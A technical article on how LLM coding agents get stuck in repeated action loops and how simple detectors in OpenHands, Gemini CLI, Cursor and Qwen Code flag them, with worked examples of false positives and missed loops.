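# Detecting repeated action loops in LLM agents with simple rules, and what the rules miss

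## How an agent works in steps and gets stuck

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking an action, reading the result and choosing the next action. Loop detection means monitoring the agent from outside for signs that it has started repeating itself without making progress. Most detectors are short pieces of code that compare the agent's latest action with its recent ones and raise a flag when too many match. Depending on the product, the flag ends the run, sends the model a warning or alerts a person.

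Developers add detectors because every step takes time and costs money, and a stuck agent does not reliably stop by itself. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a study of agent tests on data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity, describes a run in which the agent was still repeating at turn 71 that it was giving up.

### The cycle of action and observation

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) describes the cycle as a thought, an action, an observation, then the next thought. The thought is reasoning that the model writes before it acts. The action is usually a tool call, which contains a tool's name and its arguments, such as "edit" and the new text of a file. The program around the model, called the harness, reads the tool call from the model's output, executes it, and adds the result to the run's history as the observation. The model then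 reads the history and chooses its next action. This history is its only record of the run, including its own earlier actions.

Roitman also gives the code for a small environment in which an agent must fix a faulty Python file. The agent can view the file, edit it, run the tests or submit. The table shows an invented run in a similar but simpler environment, where the tests run only when the agent asks for them.

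| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | view the file | the code |
| 2 | run the tests | 2 of 3 tests fail |
| 3 | edit: first correction | file saved |
| 4 | run the tests | 1 of 3 tests fails |
| 5 | edit: second correction | file saved |
| 6 | run the tests | all 3 tests pass |
| 7 | submit | the run ends |

A seven-step history is short, but in a long run the history outgrows what the model can read at once, and the harness has to shorten it. One method, context compression, replaces the older part with a summary. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, compressed the history whenever it passed 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and had the acting model write the summary. Roitman's example harness uses a cruder method: it keeps the opening request and deletes the oldest messages after it. Either method can remove the record of an action, and the model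 may then take the same action again. For one small model, compression roughly doubled the share of runs in which Chen and colleagues found a loop. The detector in Roitman's code keeps its own list of past actions outside the text that the model reads, so shortening the history does not affect it.

### Ways of getting stuck

Suppose the agent in the table never finds its second correction. After step 4, it might keep rerunning the tests without changing the file, each time reading that one test fails. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* describes a real case in which an agent typed "HEAD NORTH" into a command-line session three times in a row.

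The agent might also alternate between two actions. For example, it might change a line, decide the change was a mistake, restore the old line, and then make the same change again.

Cycles can be longer than two actions. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) includes a run in which GPT-3.5 had to put a clean bar of soap on a countertop in a text-based household game. The agent opened cabinet 1, closed it, tried to examine cabinet 2 without walking over to it, and examined cabinet 1 instead. It repeated these four actions several times and ended by examining cabinet 2 three times in a row. GPT-4, given the same task, searched the room place by place and found the soap on the countertop.

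These are all loops, in which the agent repeats an action or a short cycle of actions and learns nothing new. An agent can also stall without repeating anything. A stall is any stretch of a run that brings the agent no nearer to its goal. For example, the agent may act at random, editing lines unrelated to the failing test. Or it may do work that looks sensible, such as renaming variables, adding comments and reading documentation, without fixing the fault.

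An agent can also repeat an action without being stalled. The agent in the table ran the tests three times with an identical call and learned something new each time. Programmers work the same way. These productive repeats are the main problem for simple detectors, because the action alone looks exactly like the action in a loop.

### Early evidence

Researchers noticed repetition as soon as they began to test agents systematically. Liu and colleagues ran 27 models through eight environments and sorted the runs by how they ended. "Task Limit Exceeded" was the most common reason for an unfinished task. It accounted for 82.5% of runs on lateral-thinking puzzles and 67.9% on a large database of linked facts, but only 23.9% in a Linux shell and none in a card game.

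A later analysis of the AgentBench runs that hit the limit traced most of them to repetition. In more than 90% of them, at least two of the model's last ten responses were near copies, scoring 0.8 or higher on Rouge-L, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. The analysis looked only at the part of each run before the harness began to drop old messages, so lost history cannot explain the result.

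The figure still needs some discounting. The benchmark put a run in this category if it used up its turns or if the model "begins to do repeated generations for many turns", so the definition itself guaranteed some repetition. The analysis also gives no matching figure for runs that finished normally, so we can't tell how much of the repetition is specific to failed runs. The models dated from 2023 and were set to always pick the most likely next word, which makes repetition harder to break once it starts. The finding supports the claim that runs which hit the limit are full of repetition, but it does not show that repetition stopped them from finishing.

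MAST, a 2025 taxonomy from UC Berkeley of how systems of several cooperating agents fail, lists "step repetition" as a separate entry. Other researchers have since applied its categories to their own agents. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which studies agents that carry out investigations, found step repetition to be the most common failure across all the models it tested, with 86 instances for the open model GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini 3 Flash.

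### The repeat rule

Nearly every simple detector is a version of one rule. For each step t the detector computes a signature x(t), which is the part of the step that it will compare. It then looks back over a window of W earlier steps and counts how often the current signature occurs there, the current step included. If the count reaches a threshold k, it raises a flag:

flag at step t if x(t) occurs at least k times among steps t − W, …, t.

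Roitman gives the simplest version, with k = 2. The signature is a hash of the tool call, a short code computed from the call's text, so identical calls always have the same hash. The detector reports a loop when the same hash appears twice no more than W steps apart.

In the coding run with W = 5, steps 1, 2 and 3 have different signatures. Step 4 has the same signature as step 2, two steps earlier, so the detector raises a flag, even though the agent has just repaired one of its two faults. Roitman's example harness checks for loops after it executes the call but before it passes the result to the model. It would run the tests, discard the result showing that only one still fails, and show the user a message that the agent seems to be stuck in a loop.

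Changing W or k does not help much. With W = 1, the detector compares only neighbouring steps, so it does not flag the healthy coding run. But it also misses an agent that alternates between two edits, because the repeats in both runs are two steps apart. At k = 2, no choice of W catches that agent without also flagging the healthy run. Raising k to 3 with W = 4 only delays the healthy run's flag until step 6, when all the tests pass.

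It is better to change the signature. Chen and colleagues include the observation in it, so a step counts as a repeat only if the same call has already returned the same result. The test runs at steps 2, 4 and 6 return different results, so none of them counts as a repeat. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) instead pairs the action with the state of the environment, because a repeated action can be useful once the state has changed. In its test environments, the state includes the agent's location and what it is carrying. The method leaves out the step number and the growing history because these change even in a loop and would stop any two steps from matching. When the agent proposes an action that it has already executed twice in the same state, the program intercepts the action and hands control to a second model for at most two actions.

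These two signatures can give different results. If the second correction in the coding run had made no difference to the tests, step 6 would have returned the same result as step 4. Chen and colleagues' rule would count that as a loop, although the agent was right to run the tests after an edit. A rule that uses the file's contents as the state would find no match, because the file had changed.

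The table compares four published rules on the healthy run and on an agent that keeps alternating between two edits. The entries for *Stop Going in Circles* are based on the assumption that the file's contents are the state.

| Rule | Signature | Window | Flag at | Healthy run | Alternating edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roitman | call | last W steps (here 5) | 2nd occurrence | flag at step 4 | flag |
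| *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* | call | consecutive turns only | 3rd occurrence | no flag | no flag |
| Chen and colleagues | call and observation | whole run | 2nd occurrence | no flag | flag |
| *Stop Going in Circles* | state and action | stored record of the run | 3rd occurrence, before execution | no flag | flag |

None of the four would flag an agent whose calls all differ, whether it acts at random or works diligently on the wrong thing.

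A rule can also count steps as repeats when they are similar but not identical. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* has a second rule for the model's written reasoning, which it calls stagnant when two consecutive passages have a Jaccard similarity above 75%. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct elements, such as words, that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct elements found in either. This looser comparison catches rephrased repeats, but it also matches some passages that differ in the one detail that matters.

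### Three questions behind one flag

People may use the same flag to judge whether the agent repeated itself, whether it is stuck now, or whether the run will fail. At step 4 of the coding run, Roitman's rule correctly flagged repetition, since the agent had made the same call twice. But the agent was not stuck, and all its tests passed two steps later.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* defines repetitive action as three or more identical calls in consecutive turns, and takes this to mean that the agent is "stuck in a persistent logic loop". The rule flagged 12.4% of one model's samples. Those samples contained identical consecutive calls, but this doesn't establish that the agent was stuck. An agent that checks three times in a row whether a slow download has finished fits the definition just as well as the one that typed "HEAD NORTH".

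Whether an agent is stuck depends on whether it is making progress, which comparing signatures does not measure. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which presents a method for analysing failed runs, defines a step loop as a group of consecutive steps that repeats an action or an intent "without advancing the task". To apply this definition, a judge has to compare the purposes, reasoning and tool results of two stretches of the run and decide whether the task has advanced. This test is closer to what a developer wants to know, but it requires an understanding of the task that a hash does not provide.

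A detector produces a false positive when it flags a run that was not stuck, and a false negative when it fails to flag a run that was. A developer who instead checks the flags against whether the run repeated actions, or against its final outcome, will get different error rates from the same detector.

The evidence is mixed on whether repetition predicts that a run will fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* reports step repetition in 71% of Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. At those rates, if a run had a 50% chance of failing, detecting repetition would lower that chance to about 45%. The study suggests that some repetition may be a natural part of exploring a problem step by step. Chen and colleagues, who count only repeats that return nothing new, found the opposite for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a compressed history, where 48% of runs with a loop failed, compared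 with 12% of those without. The studies also used different tasks and models, so the difference in what they count may not fully explain the contrast.

Even the second result is a poor predictor of failure. Runs with a loop failed four times as often as runs without one, but 52% of them still succeeded, so a harness that stopped every run at its first loop would have ended more runs that went on to succeed than runs that went on to fail. As a record of repetition, the same flags contain no errors, because the rule that raises them is also the definition of a loop.

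## OpenHands: five rules over the recent history

OpenHands, formerly OpenDevin, is an open-source coding agent that first appeared in early 2024. It edits files, runs shell commands and browses the web, and it can work unsupervised. Its loop detector, StuckDetector, applies five rules to the latest events of a run.

OpenHands has had two versions of the detector. In 2025 the developers moved the agent's core from the main repository to a separate software development kit (SDK), according to Agent Camp's *OpenHands 源码剖析*, a Chinese-language guide to the source code. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), a paper on agent frameworks, checked both repositories in July 2026 and found only the application and its server in the main one. A copy of the older detector on Hugging Face contains all five rules as code. The project's documentation describes the current detector's rules in words, and they differ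 from the older rules in several places.

The current detector is on by default. If it misses a loop, the run can continue for up to 500 steps, the default limit given in *Get Conversation*, a page in OpenHands' agent server reference. When it flags a loop, the run's status changes to "stuck". The OpenHands SDK reference lists "stuck" as a terminal status, like "finished" and "error", so a false positive can end a healthy run.

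### Which events the detector reads

OpenHands stores a run as a list of events, mainly messages, actions and observations. Before applying any rule, the older code removes the user's messages and the empty placeholder events that some steps leave behind. If fewer than three events remain, it doesn't flag a loop. Otherwise it collects the last four actions and the last four observations in separate lists, without checking which observation belongs to which action. This works while the agent takes one action at a time, because each action then has one result.

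In headless mode, used for automated runs and tests, the older code checks the entire run. In interactive mode, it checks only the events after the user's last message, as OpenHands also explains in its older documentation. One reason to restart the count, according to Agent Camp, is that a new message may change the task, so earlier repetition no longer shows that the agent is stuck.

One of the project's own tests, which appears in Qodo's *Testing Stuck Detection Patterns and Error Handling in OpenHands*, shows how a user message affects the count. The agent runs "ls", which lists the files in a folder, four times with the same result, and the detector raises a flag in both modes. The user then writes "Hello". In interactive mode the flag disappears. It is still absent after two more ls commands but returns after four, because the detector counts only the commands run since the message.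 In headless mode the flag remains because the code has removed the greeting from the list.

The current detector treats every run as interactive. It scans a fixed number of recent events so that it doesn't have to load a long history from disk. If those events include a user message, it considers only what came after it.

This matters even when no user is present. In the SDK, an agent that writes a message instead of calling a tool ends its turn and waits for an answer. For automated runs, OpenHands offers a function that answers "Please continue" on the user's behalf, up to ten times. The detector treats each of these answers as a user message and restarts its count from zero. It therefore never flags an agent that responds to every one with "The task is complete" but doesn't call the tool that would end the run. Only the limit of ten answers stops the exchange. The older headless mode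 would have ignored the automatic answers and flagged the third identical message.

### The five rules

The table sets the older code beside the current documentation.

| Rule | Older code | Current documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Identical pairs | last 4 actions equal and last 4 observations equal | same action and same observation, 4 or more times |
| Repeated errors | last 3 actions equal, all 3 results errors | same action leading to errors, 3 or more times |
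| Repeated messages | last 3 agent messages identical, no observation between them | 3 or more consecutive agent messages |
| Alternation | two pairs alternate over the last 6 steps | two pairs alternate for "6+ cycles" |
| Context-window errors | 10 or more compressions, with 2 in direct succession among the last 10 | repeated context-window errors, no number |

The rule for identical pairs is the repeat rule with the action and observation as its signature, a window of three earlier steps and a threshold of four. The four steps must be consecutive, so a single different action restarts the count. Chen and colleagues' rule, by contrast, would find a match anywhere earlier in the run.

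The detector allows only three attempts at an action that keeps producing errors. In the older code, the errors can differ. Another of the project's tests repeats an invalid command and receives "Command not found", then "Command still not found or another error", then "Different error", and the detector still raises a flag. Such a flag can be wrong. If an agent trying to reach a server reads first that the connection failed, then that the server is starting, and then that it is loading its data, it should try again. According to OpenHands's current guide, the detector compares errors by their messages, but the guide's description of this rule requires only repeated errors, so it is unclear whether three different errors still count.

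The rule also covers fewer failures than its name suggests. The SDK has a separate event for errors, which OpenHands defines as coming from the agent program and not from the model's output. In the older code, the result of a shell command includes its exit code, the number a program returns when it ends (normally zero for success). A failed command can therefore come back as an ordinary observation with a non-zero exit code, in which case the agent gets four attempts under the rule for identical pairs instead of three.

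The older version adds a special case for Python code. Three attempts that end in one of three common syntax errors count as a loop only if the error stays on the same line. According to a comment in one test, this avoids false positives. This is the only check in the five rules for a sign that the work itself has changed.

The two versions differ most in how they treat messages. The older code requires three identical messages, while the current guide requires only three in a row "without user input or meaningful progress". Agent Camp illustrates the current rule with an agent that writes three different sentences about needing to think. The older code would let that agent continue. The current rule catches agents that talk without acting, but also agents that send three useful progress reports in a row.

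Alternation means the agent switches between two actions and gets the same two results each time. In the project's test, the agent alternates between listing a folder and reading a file, and the rule flags the loop at the sixth step. The guide's "6+ cycles" is ambiguous. A cycle could be one action with its result, which would match the older code, or one full round of both actions, which would let the agent take twelve steps before being flagged.

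The last rule concerns the harness more than the agent. If compressing the history frees too little space, the model's next attempt to read it fails too, and the program can keep compressing without the agent taking any action. A comment in the older code defines the pattern as repeated compressions with no other event between them. But once a run contains ten compressions, the code flags it if any two consecutive compressions among the last ten have nothing between them. A long run that compressed its history eight times without trouble and then twice in a row would be flagged. In the current SDK, developers can change the thresholds of the other four rules, but the reference lists no setting for this one.

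### When two events count as equal

All these counts depend on which events the detector treats as the same. In the older code, every shell command result carries a process number that changes with each command, so no two results would match if the detector compared whole events. In 2024, under *Fix/update controller is_stuck()* on GitHub, one developer proposed ignoring the number. A reviewer agreed, adding that only the "content" of an observation mattered.

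The later code ignores both the number and the output. It treats two command results as equal if they have the same command and exit code. The rule already requires the commands to match, so comparing the observations adds only a check of the exit code. For shell commands, "same action, same observation" is therefore close to the simplest kind of rule, which checks only the call. Most other observations, such as the contents of a file opened with the agent's reading tool, must match in full. The rule can therefore give different results for the same file depending on whether the agent reads it through the shell or the tool.

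The current guide defines a match differently. Observations match if they come from the same tool and have the same content. Actions match if they have the same tool, the same content and the same agent's thought. The comparison leaves out event numbers, usage statistics and the time the program recorded the event, but a time printed in a command's output counts as content.

The older code also seems to include the agent's thought in the comparison. It compares whole actions by default, and one exception has a comment that the thought is ignored there, which would be unnecessary if the thought were always ignored. This exception covers edits made through a Python function that replaces a passage in a file. For these edits, the code compares only the first three lines of the call, so it still counts a nearly identical edit as a repeat.

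### Five short runs

The next table shows the results of applying both versions by hand to five invented runs. In every run except the third, the agent writes either the same thought before each repeated action or no thought at all. All commands go through the shell.

| Run | Older code | Current documentation | Is the agent stuck? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the last line of a growing log | flag at step 4 | no flag | no |
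| Reruns tests on unchanged code; the output includes the running time | flag at step 4 | no flag | yes |
| Lists an unchanged folder, with a new thought each time | no flag | no flag | yes |
| Repeats a cycle of three actions | no flag | no flag | yes |
| Runs tests, edits, runs tests, with a new edit each time | no flag | no flag | no |

In the first run, the agent has started a long training job and reads the last line of its log every few minutes. The readings show round 1, then 2, then 3, then 4. The command is always the same and always succeeds, so the older code finds four equal pairs and raises a false positive. Comparing the content fixes this because every line is new. But if the job spends a long time on one round, four readings can be identical, and both versions raise a flag. Those readings don't show whether the job has crashed or is just slow.

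Comparing the content causes the opposite error in the second run, where the agent from the opening example keeps rerunning its tests without touching the file. Many test programs print how long they took, so one observation ends with "1 failed, 2 passed in 0.31s" and the next with "1 failed, 2 passed in 0.29s". Only the duration has changed, but the current comparison treats the two results as different and misses the loop. The older code ignores the text and catches it. A detector could avoid both errors by removing times and durations from the output before comparing it, but its developers would have to know which numbers matter, because the growing log also differs from one reading to the next by a single number.

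In the third run, the agent lists the same folder four times and gets the same files. Before each command it writes a slightly different thought, such as "Let me see what is here" and then "I should check the files first". Because the thoughts differ, the actions no longer match, and neither version raises a flag. Even if a new thought signals a new plan, the agent learns nothing by running the same command and getting the same result. Rewording the thought would not hide this loop from the exact-matching rule of Chen and colleagues, which ignores the thought and differences in formatting.

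The fourth run repeats three actions in a fixed order, with the same results each time: open a file, run the tests, search the project for a word. The rule for identical pairs doesn't trigger because the last four actions are never all the same. The alternation rule doesn't trigger either, because it compares every second action, and in a cycle of three those always differ. The agent could go through the cycle 166 times before reaching the default limit of 500 steps. GPT-3.5's four-action cycle in the AgentBench soap task would have gone undetected in the same way, and the three identical actions at the end of that run were one short of the threshold for identical pairs.

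Both versions handle the last run correctly. The test command recurs at every second step, and the older code treats its results as equal as long as some test fails, but each edit is new, so the alternation is incomplete. This protection depends on the agent making its changes through different actions. Suppose instead that a project has four faulty files and the agent uses a script that repairs the next one each time it runs. The agent alternates between the script and the tests, running each three times. One file is still faulty, so the tests have failed each time with the same exit code. The older code raises a flag at step 6, although one more run of the script would have repaired the last file. The current version does not raise the flag if the test report lists fewer failures each time.

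A small change to the last run produces a loop that neither version catches. The agent changes a line, runs the tests, restores the old line, runs the tests, and starts again. Without the tests, the agent would alternate between changing and restoring the line, and the detector would flag the loop at step 6. Running the tests after each edit is good practice, but it makes the cycle four steps long, so the alternation rule finds a change where it needs a restoration to match.

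These runs are deliberately awkward, so the number of mistakes in the table can't be used to estimate how often either version errs in practice. They do show that since the developers began to compare the output, the growing log no longer causes a false positive, but a changing time of day or duration can hide a loop.

### The agent that does as it is told

OpenHands' guide includes an example program that demonstrates the detector. The user asks the agent to run `ls` five times in a row. The folder does not change, so the detector flags the run as stuck after the fourth identical pair of command and output.

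This works well as a demonstration because it reliably produces the pattern, but the flag is wrong as a judgement about the agent. The agent has carried out four fifths of its instructions and needs one more command to finish, so if the flag ends the run, the detector causes the run's only failure.

The detector examines only the events after the user's last message, which excludes the message that asked for the repetition. None of the five rules compares the agent's actions with its task. The project's own example therefore contradicts Agent Camp's claim that the detector fires only when an agent is really stuck. Agent Camp contrasts the detector with the coding agent Aider, which stops after a fixed number of retries.

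Real tasks may require similar repetition, such as running a command ten times to measure how long it takes, or calling a service repeatedly to see whether it ever fails. Under the current comparison, four identical successful responses would trigger a flag. A developer who expects such tasks can raise the threshold for identical pairs (a value of six would let the five ls commands through) or turn the detector off. However, with a higher threshold, agents that are stuck waste more steps before the detector flags them.

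The example also depends on how the agent words its thoughts, because the current comparison includes them. An agent that wrote "first listing", "second listing" and so on would finish all five commands without a flag. Numbering steps this way would prevent the false positive, but it would also keep a stuck agent from being detected.

### Several actions in one response

The rules were written when models usually chose one action at a time. Many models can now request several in one response. The SDK supports this by default and gives the actions from one response a shared identifier. Only the first action includes the model's thought. Developers can also let the actions run in parallel, and the OpenHands documentation gives the example of reading three files at once.

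In November 2025 the contributor CLFutureX (2025) proposed a new rule for such responses. CLFutureX argues that the existing rules rely on a strict one-to-one pairing of actions with observations, and that they count single actions when they should count the model's decisions. The rules can therefore miss an agent that repeats the same group of actions.

Whether the older code detects a repeated group of actions depends on the size of the group. Suppose a model lists a folder and reads a file in every response, and always gets the same results in the same order. The older code treats this as an ordinary alternation and flags it after three responses. If the model adds a third action to each response, the events form a cycle of three, which the alternation rule never matches.

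Identical actions in a single response can also trigger the detector too early. If a model answered the request in the official example with five ls calls in one response, only the first would carry the thought. The other four would match one another and satisfy the rule for identical pairs, even though the model had made only one decision. In Agent Camp's simplified version of the program, the check comes after each complete step, so all five commands would already have run when the detector declared the agent stuck.

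The proposed rule groups events by their shared identifier and compares the groups. It flags a loop if the last three responses have the same actions and errors, or if the last four have the same actions and observations. It applies only when a run has at least twelve events and at least one of the responses contains several actions, so it does not change how single actions are handled.

A collaborator on the project, enyst, agreed that the detector did not really take several calls into account, but doubted that the new rule was necessary. Enyst could not recall a report of a model getting stuck this way and asked for a log of a real case. Enyst said the existing rules were "purely from experience": the developers had met each loop in practice, and the fixed numbers approximated what had caused trouble. Enyst also said that the best models had almost stopped getting stuck over the previous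 six to twelve months. CLFutureX suggested that the problem might arise when tool calls time out and promised to test this later. Enyst replied that the model would receive the timeout as an error and could change its approach.

Adding rules only for loops that have occurred keeps the detector small, which helps because every new rule brings its own false positives. But a lack of reports is weak evidence that other loops don't occur. A loop that no rule matches goes unflagged, and the user may see only a long run that reached its limit. The claim about the best models is also too general, since Chen and colleagues found loops in Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs with a compressed history, although their rule needs only one repeat to flag a loop.

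The project does not appear to have adopted the proposal. An automatic notice flagged it as inactive on December 5, 2025, and no reviewer had approved it. OpenHands' current SDK reference still lists the same five patterns, with adjustable thresholds for four of them and no rule for groups of actions. Agent Camp's description, based on the source code from mid-2026, doesn't include such a rule either.

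## Gemini CLI and Cursor: checks on calls, on text and by a second model query

Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent for the command line, has a rule for repeated calls much like those in OpenHands. It also checks the model's text for repetition and, in long runs, asks a model whether the agent is looping. Google (2025) outlines the three checks in the detector's source code. According to Mintlify's reference to the program's settings, they are on by default. The same reference gives no default limit on turns (a turn is one response from the model, with any actions it requests), so the agent can go on indefinitely if all three checks miss a loop.

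### Counting identical calls

The first check combines a tool's name and arguments into a key and compares it with the key of the previous call. A counter goes up by one if the keys match and resets to one if they differ. The program flags a loop when the counter reaches five. Another coding agent's detector, koda_core's *loop_guard.rs*, is modelled on Gemini CLI and uses the same threshold.

The key leaves out the result and the agent's thought, so some of the runs used to test OpenHands' rules turn out differently. When an agent reads the last line of a growing log for the fifth time, the check flags it, although every line is new. But the check also flags an agent that reruns its tests on unchanged code for the fifth time, because the changing duration in the output no longer matters. It likewise flags an agent that lists an unchanged folder for the fifth time, however the agent words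 its thoughts.

One of koda_core's tests runs twenty cycles of reading a file, making a new edit and running the tests, and passes only if nothing is flagged. This way of working is common, and koda_core avoids flagging it by restarting the count at each different call. The same rule would miss an agent that made the same useless edit in every cycle, or one that alternated between the same two calls, which OpenHands would flag at the sixth step.

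### Searching the text for repeated chunks

A model can also get stuck inside a single response, writing the same sentence over and over without calling a tool. A count of calls never sees this, so Gemini CLI's second check works on the text itself while the model is still producing it. The steps are as follows:

1. The program adds each new piece of text to a stored history. When the history grows too long, it deletes the oldest part and adjusts the recorded positions to match.
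2. It slides a window of fixed size along the text and takes out one chunk at a time.
3. It computes a hash of the chunk and looks for the same hash among the earlier chunks. If the hash is new, it stores it with the chunk's position.
4. If the hash is already there, it compares the characters themselves, because two different texts can occasionally have the same hash.
5. If the characters match too, it adds the new position to the list for that chunk. It raises a flag once the chunk has occurred a set number of times with an average distance between occurrences of no more than five chunk lengths.

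The last condition is there because people and models reuse phrases. "Now I will run the tests" may appear many times in a long run without anything being wrong, but the repeats are usually far apart.

A chunk is 50 characters long, so the average distance can be at most 250 characters. If a model keeps repeating a 200-character paragraph, each chunk recurs every 200 characters, and with a threshold of ten occurrences the program would raise a flag after about 1,850 characters. It would miss a repeated 300-character paragraph, because the chunks recur too far apart. The rule can also flag legitimate text. With the same threshold, it would flag a list of products at the tenth entry if every 200-character entry contained the same 100-character warning.

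The program switches off the text check inside code blocks because legitimate code is often repetitive. A table of test data, for instance, may contain dozens of nearly identical lines. With the check off, the program also misses a model stuck repeating one line of code inside such a block, unless another check catches it. A new prompt from the user clears the text history and the records of the other two checks.

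### Asking a model whether the run is looping

The third check starts only in long runs. The program periodically sends a model the recent history and asks whether the agent has stopped making progress. This can catch loops the other two checks miss, such as a cycle of three different calls by an agent that writes no text between them. It is also the only one of the three that can consider the purpose of a repetition.

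Until March 2026, the checking model saw recent turns but not the user's request, and it flagged legitimate work as loops, such as adding a header to many files or making the same change throughout a project. *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives* (SandyTao520, 2026) traced these errors to several causes and changed the check to address them.

| | Before | Since March 2026 |
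|---|---|---|
| First check | turn 30 | turn 40 |
| Default interval | 3 turns | 10 turns |
| Minimum interval | 5 turns | 7 turns |
| User's request | left out | included |
| Work exempted as progress | step-by-step edits to one file | also the same work across many files |

The old instructions contributed to the problem. Their loose wording, such as "a decent number of times", encouraged the model to see loops. They also did not require it to compare the arguments of the calls, so it could mistake edits to twenty different files for one edit repeated twenty times. The new instructions require the model to compare file paths, line numbers and content. They also list repeated builds and gradual debugging as normal work.

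Checking later and less often gives the model fewer chances to misjudge a healthy run. At the minimum interval, an 80-turn run would have had 11 checks under the old settings and has 6 under the new ones. If each check had an independent 2% chance of misjudging a healthy run, the chance of at least one false positive would fall from about 20% to 11%. The 2% is invented, and a model that misreads a task once will probably misread it again, so the real improvement may be smaller. Agents that really are stuck also go undetected for longer. One that begins a three-call cycle at turn 5 now runs for at least 35 turns before any check can catch it.

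Adding the request probably matters more than the timing. Forty similar edits make sense if the user asked the agent to "add a licence header to every file", but without that request even a careful reader might suspect a loop. The shortened history may not contain the results of tool calls, so SandyTao520 also removed instructions that assumed the model could see them. Without those results, the model can't tell whether the fifth run of the tests failed in the same way as the fourth, even if it has the request. Adding the request also created a new risk that the model might mistake something in it for an instruction about how to judge the run. After an automated reviewer pointed this out, the developers put the request inside tags that mark it as the user's text.

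The published change comes with 51 passing tests of the detector's code, including two new ones that check when the program includes the user's request. The tests show that the program sends the question to the model as intended, but they don't measure how often the model answers correctly, so there is no figure for how many false positives the revision removed.

A false positive from any of the three checks is now less disruptive. The program responds to a first flag by asking the agent to step back and reconsider, and ends the turn only at a second flag. *feat(loop-reduction): implement iterative loop detection and model feedback*, by aishaneeshah, introduced this change.

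### A long search in Gemini CLI

One reported false positive is hard to explain with any of the three checks. In *Long-running shell commands incorrectly trigger loop detection*, LyalinDotCom describes running a broad text search over a large codebase. The search took a long time, and the user saw no sign that it was still running. Eventually a warning about a potential loop appeared, with the option to keep loop detection on or disable it.

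LyalinDotCom attributes the warning to the length of the search, but none of the three checks measures time. The first needs five identical calls, the second needs repeated text from the model, and the third counts turns, so a single slow command should not trigger any of them. Perhaps the agent had already made the same call several times, or the third check happened to be due. The issue was closed with no diagnosis or fix in the discussion. It shows that a loop warning can mislead a user who has no other way to tell what the program is doing.

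### Cursor: repeated words, digits and key presses

Cursor is a commercial code editor with a built-in agent. Most of what is known about its loop detector comes from users' complaints and staff replies on the company's forum. These individual reports show what kinds of repetition can cause trouble, but they give no error rate because they don't include how many healthy runs the detector has stopped or how many real loops it has caught.

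Artem (2025), in *False positive loop detection when using custom model (qwen3-coder-plus)*, reported that Cursor kept stopping an agent that was searching a project for duplicated code. Artem was using a model from Alibaba's Qwen family through Artem's own server. Before each group of calls, the model wrote that it needed to study the project's main modules and would read files in parallel. This text was nearly the same each time, but different calls followed it. The agent read a single configuration file after one explanation and three other files at once after another. After a few such turns, Cursor ended the run with the message "Unrecoverable agent model looping detected".

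Artem concluded that the detector gave too much weight to the explanations and too little to the calls. A staff member called the case a known false positive but did not confirm the cause, and asked for logs showing that the calls differed while the text repeated. Artem had already told the model to write a different comment before every call, because identical comments made Cursor flag it as stuck. That instruction did not prevent the failure Artem reported.

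Artem later wrote that the problem had gone away. By then Cursor had released updates, the model had improved and Artem's server was adding its own instruction, so we can't tell which of the three helped. Artem also had the impression that false positives were very rare with Cursor's built-in models and much more common with Qwen models. If that is right, a detector tuned on the output of some models may misclassify the output of others that describe their work differently.

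In another report, *[Bug] False positive in Agent Looping detection*, the repetition was part of a correct answer. A user asked for an explanation of the internet's move from IPv4 to IPv6, with the address 2001:db8::1 written out as 128 binary digits. Without separators, the full address contains 98 zeros in a row, most of which the double colon abbreviates. Cursor cut the answer off in the middle of the zeros and reported that the model was stuck in a repeating response pattern.

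The error message advised the user to try another model or start a new conversation. Neither helped, because any correct answer would contain the zeros in the address. Cursor's staff suggested printing the digits in a code block or splitting them into groups of eight. When the user ruled out code blocks in the prompt, the detector stopped the answer again, this time with a third model. When the user required a code block, the answer went through. This is good evidence that the format of the text caused the flag, and it suggests that Cursor, like Gemini CLI, is more tolerant of repetition in code.

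Whether Gemini CLI's text check flags such a case depends heavily on the chunk size. In a run of 98 zeros, the check would find 49 identical chunks with its 50-character window, which moves one character at a time. That is far above a threshold of ten. With a 100-character window it would find none, because the run is shorter than the window. Larger chunks would avoid flagging this answer, but they would also miss a model that repeats itself for only a short stretch.

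*How to disable loop detection?*, a report on a version of Cursor from late October 2025, describes a task in which the actions themselves were repetitive. The user had asked the agent to play a game from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games for testing AI systems. The agent pressed an arrow key, took a screenshot to see the result, and pressed a key again. A staff member explained that this sequence looks repetitive to the algorithm even though it is valid.

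Pressing the same key four times can move a character four squares, with each screenshot showing something new. A rule that compared screenshots could distinguish these productive repeats from those where the character has walked into a wall and the picture no longer changes. Staff suggested rephrasing the request so that the agent would not take a screenshot after every action. That might avoid triggering the detector, but the agent would no longer see the result of each action.

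In a fourth thread, *Connectivity issues abruptly break running streams of changes*, staff acknowledged that the detector can also fire wrongly during long tasks with many changes. Staff said in both late-2025 threads that nobody could turn the detector off. In the later thread about IPv6, they offered workarounds but no setting to disable it.

### Qwen Code: an exact guard that stayed on for one day

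Qwen Code, a coding agent that Alibaba's Qwen team built from Gemini CLI, has the opposite default. Its loop detection, including the count of identical calls, is off by default to avoid interruptions by false positives, according to the project's settings. For one day in June 2026, the count of identical calls ran even when loop detection was off, until *fix(core): honor skipLoopDetection for the deterministic tool-call loop* (wenshao, 2026) made it follow the setting on June 15.

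The exception began with a bug report that a service supplying the model could send the same tool call with the same arguments repeatedly, and Qwen Code would execute it every time. In *fix(core): hard-stop repeated identical tool calls*, he-yufeng (2026) first proposed a guard that stopped the agent at the tenth identical call, but only in the interactive interface. Reviewing the proposal, wenshao tested it with a fake model service that always asked for the same shell command. The interactive program stopped after nine executions. In unattended mode, it executed the command 60 times before the test ended.

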